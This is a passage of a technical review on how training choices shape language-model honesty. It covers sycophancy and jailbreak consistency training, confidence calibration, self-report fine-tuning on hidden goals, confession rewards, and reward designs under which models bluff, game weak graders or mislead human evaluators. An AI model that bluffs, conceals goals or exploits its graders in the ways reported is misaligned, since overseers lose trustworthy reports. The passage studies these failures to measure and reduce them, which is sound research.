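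Without a useful filter, the model's own text beat Wikipedia text in only six of the nine combinations of model and subject. Using the probe to remove true claims that Mistral did not seem to believe from the Wikipedia text raised its score from 54.9 to 66.9 percent. Whether a claim matches what the model knows therefore seems to matter at least as much as who wrote it. The probe needed Wikipedia-based labels for a separate group of 250 people, so the method still uses some outside information.

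### Consistency training

A model may answer a plain question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user favors it. This is sycophancy, and it is a failure of honesty if the model still believes its original answer. Consistency training is meant to prevent sycophancy by pairing a clean prompt, which contains only the question, with an altered prompt that adds a remark such as "I think it's B", where B is wrong. The model learns to respond to the altered prompt as it would to the clean one.

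*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT on a model's own answers with SFT on "stale" answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the first, the model answered each clean prompt once before training, and SFT then taught it to give the same answer to an altered version of the prompt. Across five Gemma and Gemini models, stale answers led to more sycophancy in four and a tie in the fifth. They also led to lower accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in all five. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was an older and weaker model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the answers' source from the effect of their quality.

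The researchers ran a closer comparison on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Here the stale answers came from the previous generation of the same model family. Neither source of answers led to consistently better behavior, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless requests after training on its predecessor's answers than on its own. But stale answers again led to consistently lower accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

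Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, treat the same SFT procedure as the off-policy baseline. Its training answers come from the model, but they stay fixed, and the model wrote them in response to the clean prompt. In the on-policy version, the student responds to the altered prompt at every step of training. A frozen copy of the starting model then reads the student's response as if it followed the clean prompt, and scores each token:

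$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the altered prompt, $x$ is the clean prompt, $y_t$ is the current token, and $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy. This is on-policy distillation with an earlier version of the model as the teacher, except that the student is given the altered prompt and the teacher is given the clean one. If the user's remark makes the student more likely to write "B" than the frozen copy is without the remark, training makes "B" less likely.

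The training set for sycophancy had 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice questions. Averaged over three models, the rate at which the model chose the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4 percent to 11.2 percent with SFT and to 8.1 percent with on-policy training. (The paper's ranges for individual models imply slightly lower averages for both methods.) After subtracting mistakes the model would have made without the user's remark, on-policy training removed 76 to 85 percent of the remark's effect, and SFT removed 36 to 72 percent. Accuracy on the clean questions hardly changed.

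In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer, and the prompt added that a leading expert had chosen saturated fat. After SFT, the model cited a trial linking the disease to high doses of beta-carotene and identified beta-carotene as the answer science supports, but chose saturated fat because of the expert. After on-policy training, it cited the same trial and chose beta-carotene.

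The on-policy version also did well on two other safety measures:

- **Jailbreaks.** Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. On-policy training still blocked about 99 percent of attacks. The paper's figures for SFT conflict, with 87 percent blocked according to the abstract and about 95 percent according to the results, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.
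- **Safety warnings.** The teacher's prompt contained a relevant fact, for instance that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student saw only a request for a recipe. On subjects that were absent from training, the on-policy version gave appropriate warnings more often than SFT for two of three models and about equally often for the third.

On-policy training also preserved general abilities better. After SFT against jailbreaks, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored below 10 percent on each of three tests, in science, mathematics and instruction following, while the on-policy version kept much of its ability. SFT against sycophancy lowered the same model's scores by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the starting level.

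SFT and on-policy training differed in more than the source of the text. For jailbreaks, SFT used a learning rate ten times as high. For sycophancy, it used one answer per clean question, while on-policy training sampled four per prompt. Only on-policy training used the teacher's probabilities. Some of the damage to gpt-oss-20b may come from its sensitivity to flaws in SFT data. In an earlier run, some training examples lacked the reasoning that should precede an answer, and the model's performance collapsed until Han and colleagues removed them. Distillation on a fixed set of the model's answers, with the same teacher probabilities, would better test whether the answers need to be freshly sampled during training.

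### Confidence learned from a teacher that sees the answer

In the sycophancy experiment, the teacher has less information than the student because it doesn't see the user's remark. Many forms of on-policy distillation do the opposite and show the teacher a correct solution. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects a model's stated confidence.

The student answers a question and then states a confidence, such as 0.85. The teacher is the same model with a correct solution in its prompt, and it scores every token the student wrote, including the confidence. Because the teacher has the solution, it gives high probability to a confidence close to 1, and the student learns to state confidences close to 1.

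The proposed remedy, CaOPD, changes only the confidence target. The student attempts each question several times, and the share of correct attempts replaces the stated confidence in both the student's text and the teacher's prompt. For example, if the student succeeds on three of eight attempts, it learns to state a confidence of 0.375. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy, science | Average confidence, science | Accuracy, tool use | Average confidence, tool use |
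|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | 67.6% | 99.6% |
| CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | 70.6% | 69.9% |

On-policy distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, because accuracy rose by more than confidence did. This doesn't support their conclusion that the method makes overconfidence worse. However, stated confidence can become almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. On tool use, the chance that Qwen3-8B gave a correct answer a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40 to 9 percent, largely because it gave nearly every answer the same confidence. CaOPD raised this chance to 56 percent.

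The model was still imperfectly calibrated after CaOPD. On tool use, its average confidence was within a point of its accuracy, but its calibration error was 0.23, down from 0.32. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so overconfidence in one group cannot cancel out underconfidence in another. The improvement partly carried over to a new subject. When trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, the model had a calibration error of 0.36 with CaOPD, compared with 0.60 with ordinary distillation.

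Both versions train on text from the current student and differ only in where the confidence target comes from. The experiment is therefore good evidence that on-policy text does not remove knowledge mismatch. A teacher that can see the solution can still teach the student to express certainty that the student has no basis for, even in contexts the student wrote.

### Training a model to admit errors

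Honesty also includes admitting mistakes. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) taught GPT-4.1 to do this with self-report fine-tuning, a form of SFT. They used 770 short conversations, in which each of 385 questions appears twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Training covers both the original answer and this reply, so the model also learns to give wrong answers.

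The researchers then tested the model on tasks in which its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) gave it a goal, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep the goal secret. When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and seldom claimed to have one when it did not. It still pursued the hidden goals about as successfully as the original model.

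Most of this transfer disappeared when the wrong answers appeared in the conversation but the model was trained only on the admissions. Li and colleagues therefore call their method on-policy, meaning that the model learns to produce the errors it admits. A later study calls the same method off-policy because the wrong answers originally came from outside the model.

That study is a 2026 post by Chaurasia, Tan and Li from SPAR, an AI safety research program. They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each question in a large multiple-choice set and kept the questions it answered correctly 40 to 80 percent of the time. One version of the training data used the model's own wrong answers, and the other used wrong options that it never chose. The questions, wording and training settings were otherwise the same. Training was ordinary SFT on fixed data in both cases, so "on-policy" here means only that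 the original model produced the errors.

In the main honesty test, each conversation already contained a right or wrong answer attributed to the model, and the system prompt told the model to argue for that answer and hide any mistake. The discrimination score is the rate at which the model admitted an error after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones, in percentage points. A separate test measured errors on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly.

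| Wrong answers used in training | Discrimination under pressure | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied from outside | 48 | 48% |
| The model's own | 5 | 11% |
| No self-report training | About 5 | About 0% or 9% |

Training on outside errors also led to better results on the tests with hidden goals. The post gives two error rates for the original model, "essentially 0%" in the introduction and 9 percent in the results. Depending on which is right, training on the model's own errors raised the error rate by about 11 points or about 2. Training on outside errors raised it by a large amount either way, and the recipe from *Spilling the Beans* led to a similar error rate of 43 percent.

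The results come from one model and mostly one random seed, so another run could give a different gap. The factual test also used versions trained on free-form answers, so the two columns may not come from the same trained models.

The factual error rates differed because the model already got the selected questions wrong 20 to 60 percent of the time, so learning to repeat its own errors in half of the examples required little change. Training on outside errors, also in half of the examples, taught it to give answers it would never have chosen. Its error rate after that training was 48 percent, close to the share of examples that contained errors.

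The difference in honesty is harder to explain, and Chaurasia and colleagues tested two possibilities. One was that the model believes its own mistakes, so admitting them does not teach it to report what it believes. They built two training sets of equal difficulty from the model's own errors. The first contained answers that the model gave 13 percent of the time on average, and the second contained answers it gave 65 percent of the time. If belief were the problem, the weakly held errors in the first set should have worked better, but both sets led to nearly the same results on a test with hidden goals, well below the results of training on outside errors.

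Both trained models rejected 89 percent of the wrong answers that came from elsewhere. This counts against the other possibility, that the model trained on its own errors had learned only to reject its own answers. That model also rejected more of its own wrong answers, 47 percent compared with 27 percent.

The belief explanation may still be partly right. Even the weakly held errors were answers the model sometimes gave, whereas it never gave the outside ones. A model that learns to state something it never believed, and then to admit that it was false, is practicing confessing to a lie, which is a different skill from admitting a sincere mistake or an unlucky guess. An experiment by Li and colleagues also supports the belief explanation. On hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, most of the transfer disappeared when the admissions matched the truth, but much of it returned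 when they matched the model's mistaken belief.

Disobedience is another possible explanation, because the tests count a model as honest when it ignores an instruction to conceal something. Li and colleagues found that self-report fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow its system prompt over a conflicting user request, with the rate falling from 72 to 61 percent. They traced the drop to training on false answers. They doubt that disobedience is the main reason for the admissions, but training on errors from outside sources could have weakened obedience more than training on the model's own errors did. Measuring how well both versions follow harmless system prompts would help test this.

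A developer can avoid the factual damage by fine-tuning a separate copy and using it only to answer questions about the original model's work. Li and colleagues found that such a copy was slightly worse at detecting hidden goals and considerably worse at describing them, though still much better than the original. The method is therefore useful for audits, but it does not make the deployed model more honest.

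### Retained knowledge and wider honesty

On-policy training fairly consistently preserved existing knowledge and ability better than off-policy training. Fresh answers preserved MMLU accuracy better than stale ones, on-policy consistency training preserved general abilities better than SFT, and training on a model's own errors did less factual damage than training on outside errors. A likely reason is that the model already gives its own text a high probability, so training on that text changes the model less. Kaplan and colleagues also got this protection with a fixed dataset of outside facts, by penalizing changes in the model's predictions.

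The results on wider honesty are mixed. The best evidence that on-policy training can transfer widely comes from *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models to abstain using a single arithmetic problem. The problem asks for the price of a long payphone call but omits the initial rate. At each of ten updates, the student wrote 32 responses, and a frozen copy of the model, prompted to abstain if the question was unanswerable, scored them token by token.

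The researchers tested the models on 744 problems in mathematics, history and science, of which 404 were unanswerable.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained, before | Unanswerable: abstained, after | Answerable: correct, before | Answerable: correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 64.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 85.9% | 92.1% | 89.1% |

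For the two larger models, abstention on unanswerable problems rose by almost 40 points, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by about 3 points. After training, they wrongly abstained on about 3 percent of answerable problems, compared with none before.

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model could already detect most of the unanswerable problems. Its reasoning identified the missing information in 316 cases, but it still gave an unsupported answer in 43 percent of them. After training, that rate was 4.5 percent. A probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems about equally well before and after training, with average AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.955. Training therefore seems to have changed whether the model acts on signs that a problem is unanswerable, while leaving its ability to detect them about the same.

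This result applies to questions that lack necessary information, not to questions about facts the model has never learned. Li and Gu warn that longer training makes the model abstain more often on difficult science questions, where gaps in its knowledge can look like missing information in the question. The method also depends on a teacher that already abstains when told it may.

The study has no off-policy version for comparison, so it can't show that using the student's own text was responsible for the result. One of its controls suggests that on-policy text alone is not enough. When the researchers restored the missing rate to the payphone problem and trained the 4-billion-parameter model in the same way, it abstained on 45.8 percent of unanswerable problems, slightly less than before training. Restoring the rate made the payphone problem solvable, so the teacher's scores gave the student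 no training signal about abstaining.

The self-report study can be read in a similar way. Its on-policy data contained errors the model already made, and training on them barely changed the model's behavior under pressure. Wider honesty may depend more on whether the training signal contradicts a dishonest habit than on who wrote the text. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies used different models and tasks. A direct test would train one Qwen3 model on the teacher's responses to the payphone problem and another on the student's, with the same token-by-token scores for both.

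## Experiments on which rewards produce honesty and which produce bluffing

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so comparing two runs that differ only in their reward shows how much the reward affects honesty. Researchers using the same algorithm and questions have trained some models that admit ignorance and others that almost never do.

### Grading that favors guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing after fine-tuning because most tests reward guessing. If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is the case $c = 0$ in the 100-question example.

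Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The rubric for the tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" lower than an answer with a made-up claim. A developer who compares training runs by benchmark scores will therefore tend to pick the model that guesses, even if another model does better on a separate hallucination test.

They propose stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" loses none. This penalty comes from solving the threshold rule $t = c/(1+c)$ for $c$. A target of 75 percent requires a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). If the question states the target, one model can do best at every target, so test designers don't have to agree on a single penalty.

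The paper also traces some of the guessing to pretraining. On arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. So demonstrations are not the only source of bluffing. Later training can still remove it by teaching the model to abstain more, because the bound doesn't apply to a model that departs from the statistics of its training text in this way.

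In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls this work "entirely theoretical". It proves what a grading rule rewards, but experiments are needed to show whether training under a different rule changes a model's behavior.

### A three-valued reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO under two rewards. One gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The other gave −1 for both abstaining and wrong answers. They also tried two kinds of supervised training. Plain SFT used the correct answer to every question. R-Tuning sampled 256 answers per question from the model and, if all 256 were wrong, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".

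All training used CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without supplied documents, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets. The last column shows the share of responses that were neither right nor wrong.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
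| GRPO, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last two rows differ only in how the reward treats abstention. Raising the score for abstaining from −1 to 0 removed about two thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of right answers by 5.7 points. Under the two-valued reward, the model learned entirely from its own text and still gave more wrong answers than before training.

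With the two-valued reward, GRPO does not favor abstaining over a wrong answer. With the three-valued reward, abstaining scores above the group average when the other answers in the group are all wrong. If the group also contains a right answer, abstaining usually scores below average, and Wei and colleagues observed that it became rarer on those questions as training went on.

The supervised labels also reduced wrong answers, but they eliminated far more right answers than the three-valued reward did. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, R-Tuning gave slightly fewer wrong answers than the three-valued reward (11.3 against 12.9 percent) but only about half as many right ones (9.8 against 18.6 percent). Refusals also spread to the GSM8K mathematics problems, where the Llama model trained with R-Tuning declined 91 percent of the questions. The one trained with the three-valued reward declined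 2.7 percent and got 84.6 percent right. Some of this damage probably comes from training on short answers without reasoning, because plain SFT lowered accuracy on the same problems from 83.0 to 16.3 percent.

Labelling questions before training by whether the model could answer them did not improve the three-valued reward either. One variant gave +1 for abstaining on questions the original model had never answered correctly. The average score (right answers minus wrong ones) fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues suspect that the labels went out of date as the model's knowledge changed.

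When the prompt included retrieved documents, the three-valued reward also improved accuracy. On CRAG, the Llama model's wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 percent and its right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 percent. In this setting, Wei and colleagues varied the score for abstaining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, according to the threshold rule.

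| Score for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the rule predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a score of 0 for abstaining is best, but their measure of success gives answers the same weights as that reward. A developer who thinks a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good would prefer the model trained with +0.5.

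### Unanswerable questions

Rewarding only correctness also weakens a model's ability to decline problems that have no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested the models on two sets of unanswerable mathematics questions and on factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Refusals fell sharply in all four models after standard training. Llama 3.1 8B declined at most 1 percent of the questions in each set, although every training prompt had told it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know.

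The researchers then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made, for example, by deleting a number needed for the solution. Only a refusal earned the reward on these. The Llama model declined 70 to 79 percent of the unanswerable test questions after this training, and two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models declined 73 to 99 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved on the mathematics sets. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell by up to 5 points on GSM8K and up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. Some of this drop may be due to bad training examples, since a manual check found that about 13 percent of the "unanswerable" versions were invalid.

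This reward addresses missing information more directly than missing knowledge. Let $u$ be the model's estimate of the probability that a question is unanswerable, and $p$ its chance of being right if the question does have an answer. The expected reward is $u$ for refusing and $(1-u)p$ for answering. The question about the Iron Bridge plainly has an answer, so $u$ is close to zero and guessing the year has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. The three-valued reward avoids this problem because it penalizes wrong answers to every question.

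### Scoring stated confidence

A model can also be honest by answering and reporting how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with each answer and rewarded it with

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

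$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

On average, the reward for correctness is highest when the model picks its most likely answer, and the penalty for misstated confidence is lowest when it reports its true chance of being right. Suppose the model gives 1779 a 60 percent chance and 1781 a 30 percent chance. The average reward is 0.36 for answering "1779, 60 percent", 0.09 for "1781, 30 percent", and 0.20 for "1779, 100 percent".

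Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score can reward the model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest guess. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, reported with 50 percent confidence, earns about −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, reported with zero confidence, earns 0.

Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to give the model reason to be uncertain. For comparison, they also trained a second model to estimate whether the first one's answers were right.

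| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding accurate confidence reduced accuracy by almost nothing. The model trained only for correctness was never trained to state its confidence, which partly explains its poor calibration on HotpotQA. But on the six other datasets, its calibration was worse than that of the untrained model, which had no training in stating confidence either.

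The expected reward is never negative when the model reports its true chance of being correct, so this reward gives it no reason to decline a question. The model is honest about its uncertainty only in the number it states, so a user who ignores that number will still see wrong years stated confidently.

### Paying for a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from that year, for honesty in a report separate from its answer. After the model answers, a system message asks it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only this report. The score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a violation.

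In an example from the post, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong, and it admitted this in its confession. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare the method to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers collect a reward for turning themselves in and also keep the proceeds.

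In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model broke an instruction in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed 22 percent of its violations.

The most informative experiment used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to write answers that exploited the weak judge, and their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate during the same training, and it eventually admitted nearly all violations. OpenAI's explanation is that describing what happened is easier than inventing a consistent false story that gets past the judge. This assumption about how hard it is to lie may not hold for a more capable model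 or a longer task.

Scoring the answer and the confession separately avoids a problem from Feng and colleagues' puzzle experiments, where penalizing a failed answer also made the honest sentence at its end less likely. But a confession does not stop the model from bluffing in the answer itself, and OpenAI describes the method as a monitoring tool. In most of the missed violations, the model had not detected the violation or the instructions were ambiguous. Like the threshold rule, confession training therefore needs a model that can detect when something is wrong.

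### Graders that miss errors

In the experiments so far, the graders could mostly tell right answers from wrong ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of what people approve of, and people can approve of a false answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes false answers harder to spot. One task was answering questions about long passages, with two different reward models. The other was writing programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer and 10 to judge a program.

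Evaluators approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after the models were trained, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent for answers about passages with one reward model, from 46.7 to 70.2 percent for such answers with the other, and from 29.6 to 47.9 percent for programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

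A later review casts serious doubt on these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to this kind of exploitation. When they fixed the bugs in one of the three experiments, they no longer found evidence that training misled people. They don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. That incentive follows from the reward, but these experiments no longer provide good evidence of how strongly models respond to it.

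An exact grader can leave the same kind of gap if it checks only part of the output. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to explain whether a post breaks a policy and then give a verdict. When the reward depended only on the verdict, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the model increasingly wrote rationales to fit the expected label instead of reasoning from the post.

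Factual errors in the explanations appeared to decline, but largely because the explanations were shorter and contained fewer claims. In runs that began with SFT, the explanations stayed well organized but contained more false or unsupported claims. Liu and colleagues responded by also grading the reasoning against a rubric, which they report made the models more faithful to the policy. A developer who wants honest explanations has to include them in the reward. Counting errors per answer can hide the problem when explanations get shorter.

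### The payoff threshold for bluffing

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a formula for when an unchecked claim will displace a checked one. A model must say whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program checks it. If it answers CORRECT, it is rewarded without a check, which represents the common case in which tests miss the bug. When the function is buggy, answering CORRECT is a bluff that always earns a reward of $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ if the checker accepts the counterexample, which happens with probability $p$, and nothing otherwise.

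If $k$ of the $n$ answers that GRPO samples for a buggy program are bluffs, the group's average expected reward is $[kb + (n-k)pr]/n$. Subtracting this from what each kind of answer earns gives the expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

In every group that contains both, training therefore favors honest attempts exactly when

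$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Developers can use this prediction because they can measure $p$ before training begins. It applies to GRPO without the usual division by the group's standard deviation. Dividing would move the threshold, and the paper estimates that for one of the models the threshold would fall to $r = b$.

In the experiments, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's counterexamples worked 73.5 percent of the time, and a bluff received a reward of 0.3. An honest attempt therefore matches a bluff on average when the reward for a working counterexample is $r = 0.3/0.735$, or about 0.41. With $r = 0.388$, an honest attempt receives 0.285 on average, slightly less than a bluff. In a group of eight with four bluffs, each bluff then has an expected advantage of about +0.007. With $r = 0.51$, an honest attempt averages 0.375 and has an expected advantage of about +0.037. The table shows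 the results over 100 training steps at four values of $r$.

| $r$ | $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy, step 20 | Buggy programs called buggy, step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 1% | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 97% | 93% | 45% |

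Below 1 the model stopped reporting bugs altogether, as predicted. At 1.25 it also stopped at first, although honest attempts paid better than bluffs. The reason is that half of the training programs were correct. On those, CORRECT is the right answer, and learning to give it there also makes the model more likely to give it on buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov add a correction for this effect. To first order, a training step makes the model more honest when

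$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_o\, g}{W_t\, b}$$

The symbols read as follows:

- $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate of counterexamples, weighted toward the buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts.
- $W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how undecided the model is on buggy and on correct programs. Each is the sum of $h(1-h)$ over those programs, where $h$ is the probability of answering BUGGY.
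- $g$ is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one on a correct program.
- $s$ is how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program.

For this model, the correction initially raised the threshold on $pr/b$ from 1 to about 2.1. As the model becomes sure of its verdicts on correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks and the threshold falls back toward 1. A run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore get worse before it gets better, which fits the row for 1.25. When the model was trained at the same ratio without correct programs, it called 92 percent of buggy programs buggy after 10 steps, compared with 26 percent in the ordinary run. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

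The same connection between the two kinds of program sets an upper limit on the payoff. Rewarding BUGGY on buggy programs also pushes the model toward BUGGY on correct ones, where it is wrong. The push outweighs the lesson from the correct programs once

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \frac{W_o\, g}{s'\, W_t\, b}$$

where $s'$ measures the influence in the opposite direction, from buggy programs to correct ones. The measured values put this limit at $pr/b$ of about 2.2. At a ratio of 3, the Qwen model called only 45 percent of correct programs correct, and a second coding model, Phi-3.5-mini, called 52 percent correct, down from 74 percent before training. A developer who tracked only how many bugs the model reported would have judged these runs the most successful.

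### A checker compared with random pay

Most of the other runs used Datalog, a simple logic language. The model had to decide whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. It could claim without proof that the goal follows, which always earned a reward of $b$, or say that it doesn't follow and list everything that does, which a checker could confirm. Across seven combinations of model and task, every run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with more than 20 percent honest verdicts. Some runs with $pr/b$ slightly below 1 also stayed honest, which simply comparing $pr$ with $b$ doesn't predict.

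To explain these results, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. The chance of a reward equaled the model's original success rate, so the lottery and the checker had the same expected value at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending at 68 to 85 percent, while all four runs with the lottery ended at 1 percent or less.

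The checker rewards only valid lists, so the model learns to write better ones. In the runs at 0.95, its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio based on the current success rate above 1. If bluffs crowd out honest attempts before this happens, too few remain for the model to improve. For a harder version of the task at 0.92, the researchers recorded a prediction before the runs finished that each run with the checker had a 4 to 13 percent chance of staying honest. None of the three stayed honest, and they ended at 20 to 47 percent, compared with almost zero for the lottery. A model that has already improved under a generous reward can tolerate a lower one.

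This work carefully shows that the average reward does not determine what a model learns. Under both rewards, the model trained on its own text, and honest verdicts initially earned the same average reward, but only the checker distinguished good evidence from bad. However, the models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and each code result comes from a single run, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger models and open-ended tasks.

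### Abstention in the same experiments

The paper's "honesty" scores are not comparable across its three tasks. In the third, a model solves grade-school math problems. It loses $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer, gains 1 for a right one, and gets 0 for "I don't know". Adding $\lambda$ to all three scores gives $b = \lambda$ for abstaining and $r = 1 + \lambda$ for answering correctly. The sure payoff now comes from saying "I don't know", so the paper counts *answering* as honest and calls it a collapse when the model claims not to know things it knows. A model that confidently guessed at every problem would score 100 percent on this measure.

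The threshold is still useful as a warning against penalties that are too high. This model solved 70.1 percent of the problems it answered, so $pr/b$ falls below 1 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.3. A penalty of 9 gives a ratio of 0.78, and in both runs at that ratio the model ended up answering at most 3 percent of problems. The best policy under that penalty would still answer whenever the model is at least 90 percent sure, which is probably true of many of these problems. Training apparently taught the model to decline in general before it learned which problems to decline. A developer who wants high confidence may have to start with a milder penalty than the threshold rule suggests.

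### What a collapsed model still represents

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether a model that bluffs has lost the ability to tell true from false. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a linear probe on the Datalog model's activations to detect whether a goal follows from the rules. They kept the probe fixed and applied it to ten models that had stopped giving honest verdicts. The probe still ranked goals that follow from the rules above goals that don't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

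The models had therefore kept most of the information they needed for an honest verdict, which supports calling their behavior bluffing. But their activations had shifted, so the probe with its original cutoff labeled 55 to 98 percent of the goals that don't follow as following, which was also the models' own answer. Using such a probe to catch a bluffing model would require recalibrating it on examples with known answers.

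## What developers have reported from their own training runs

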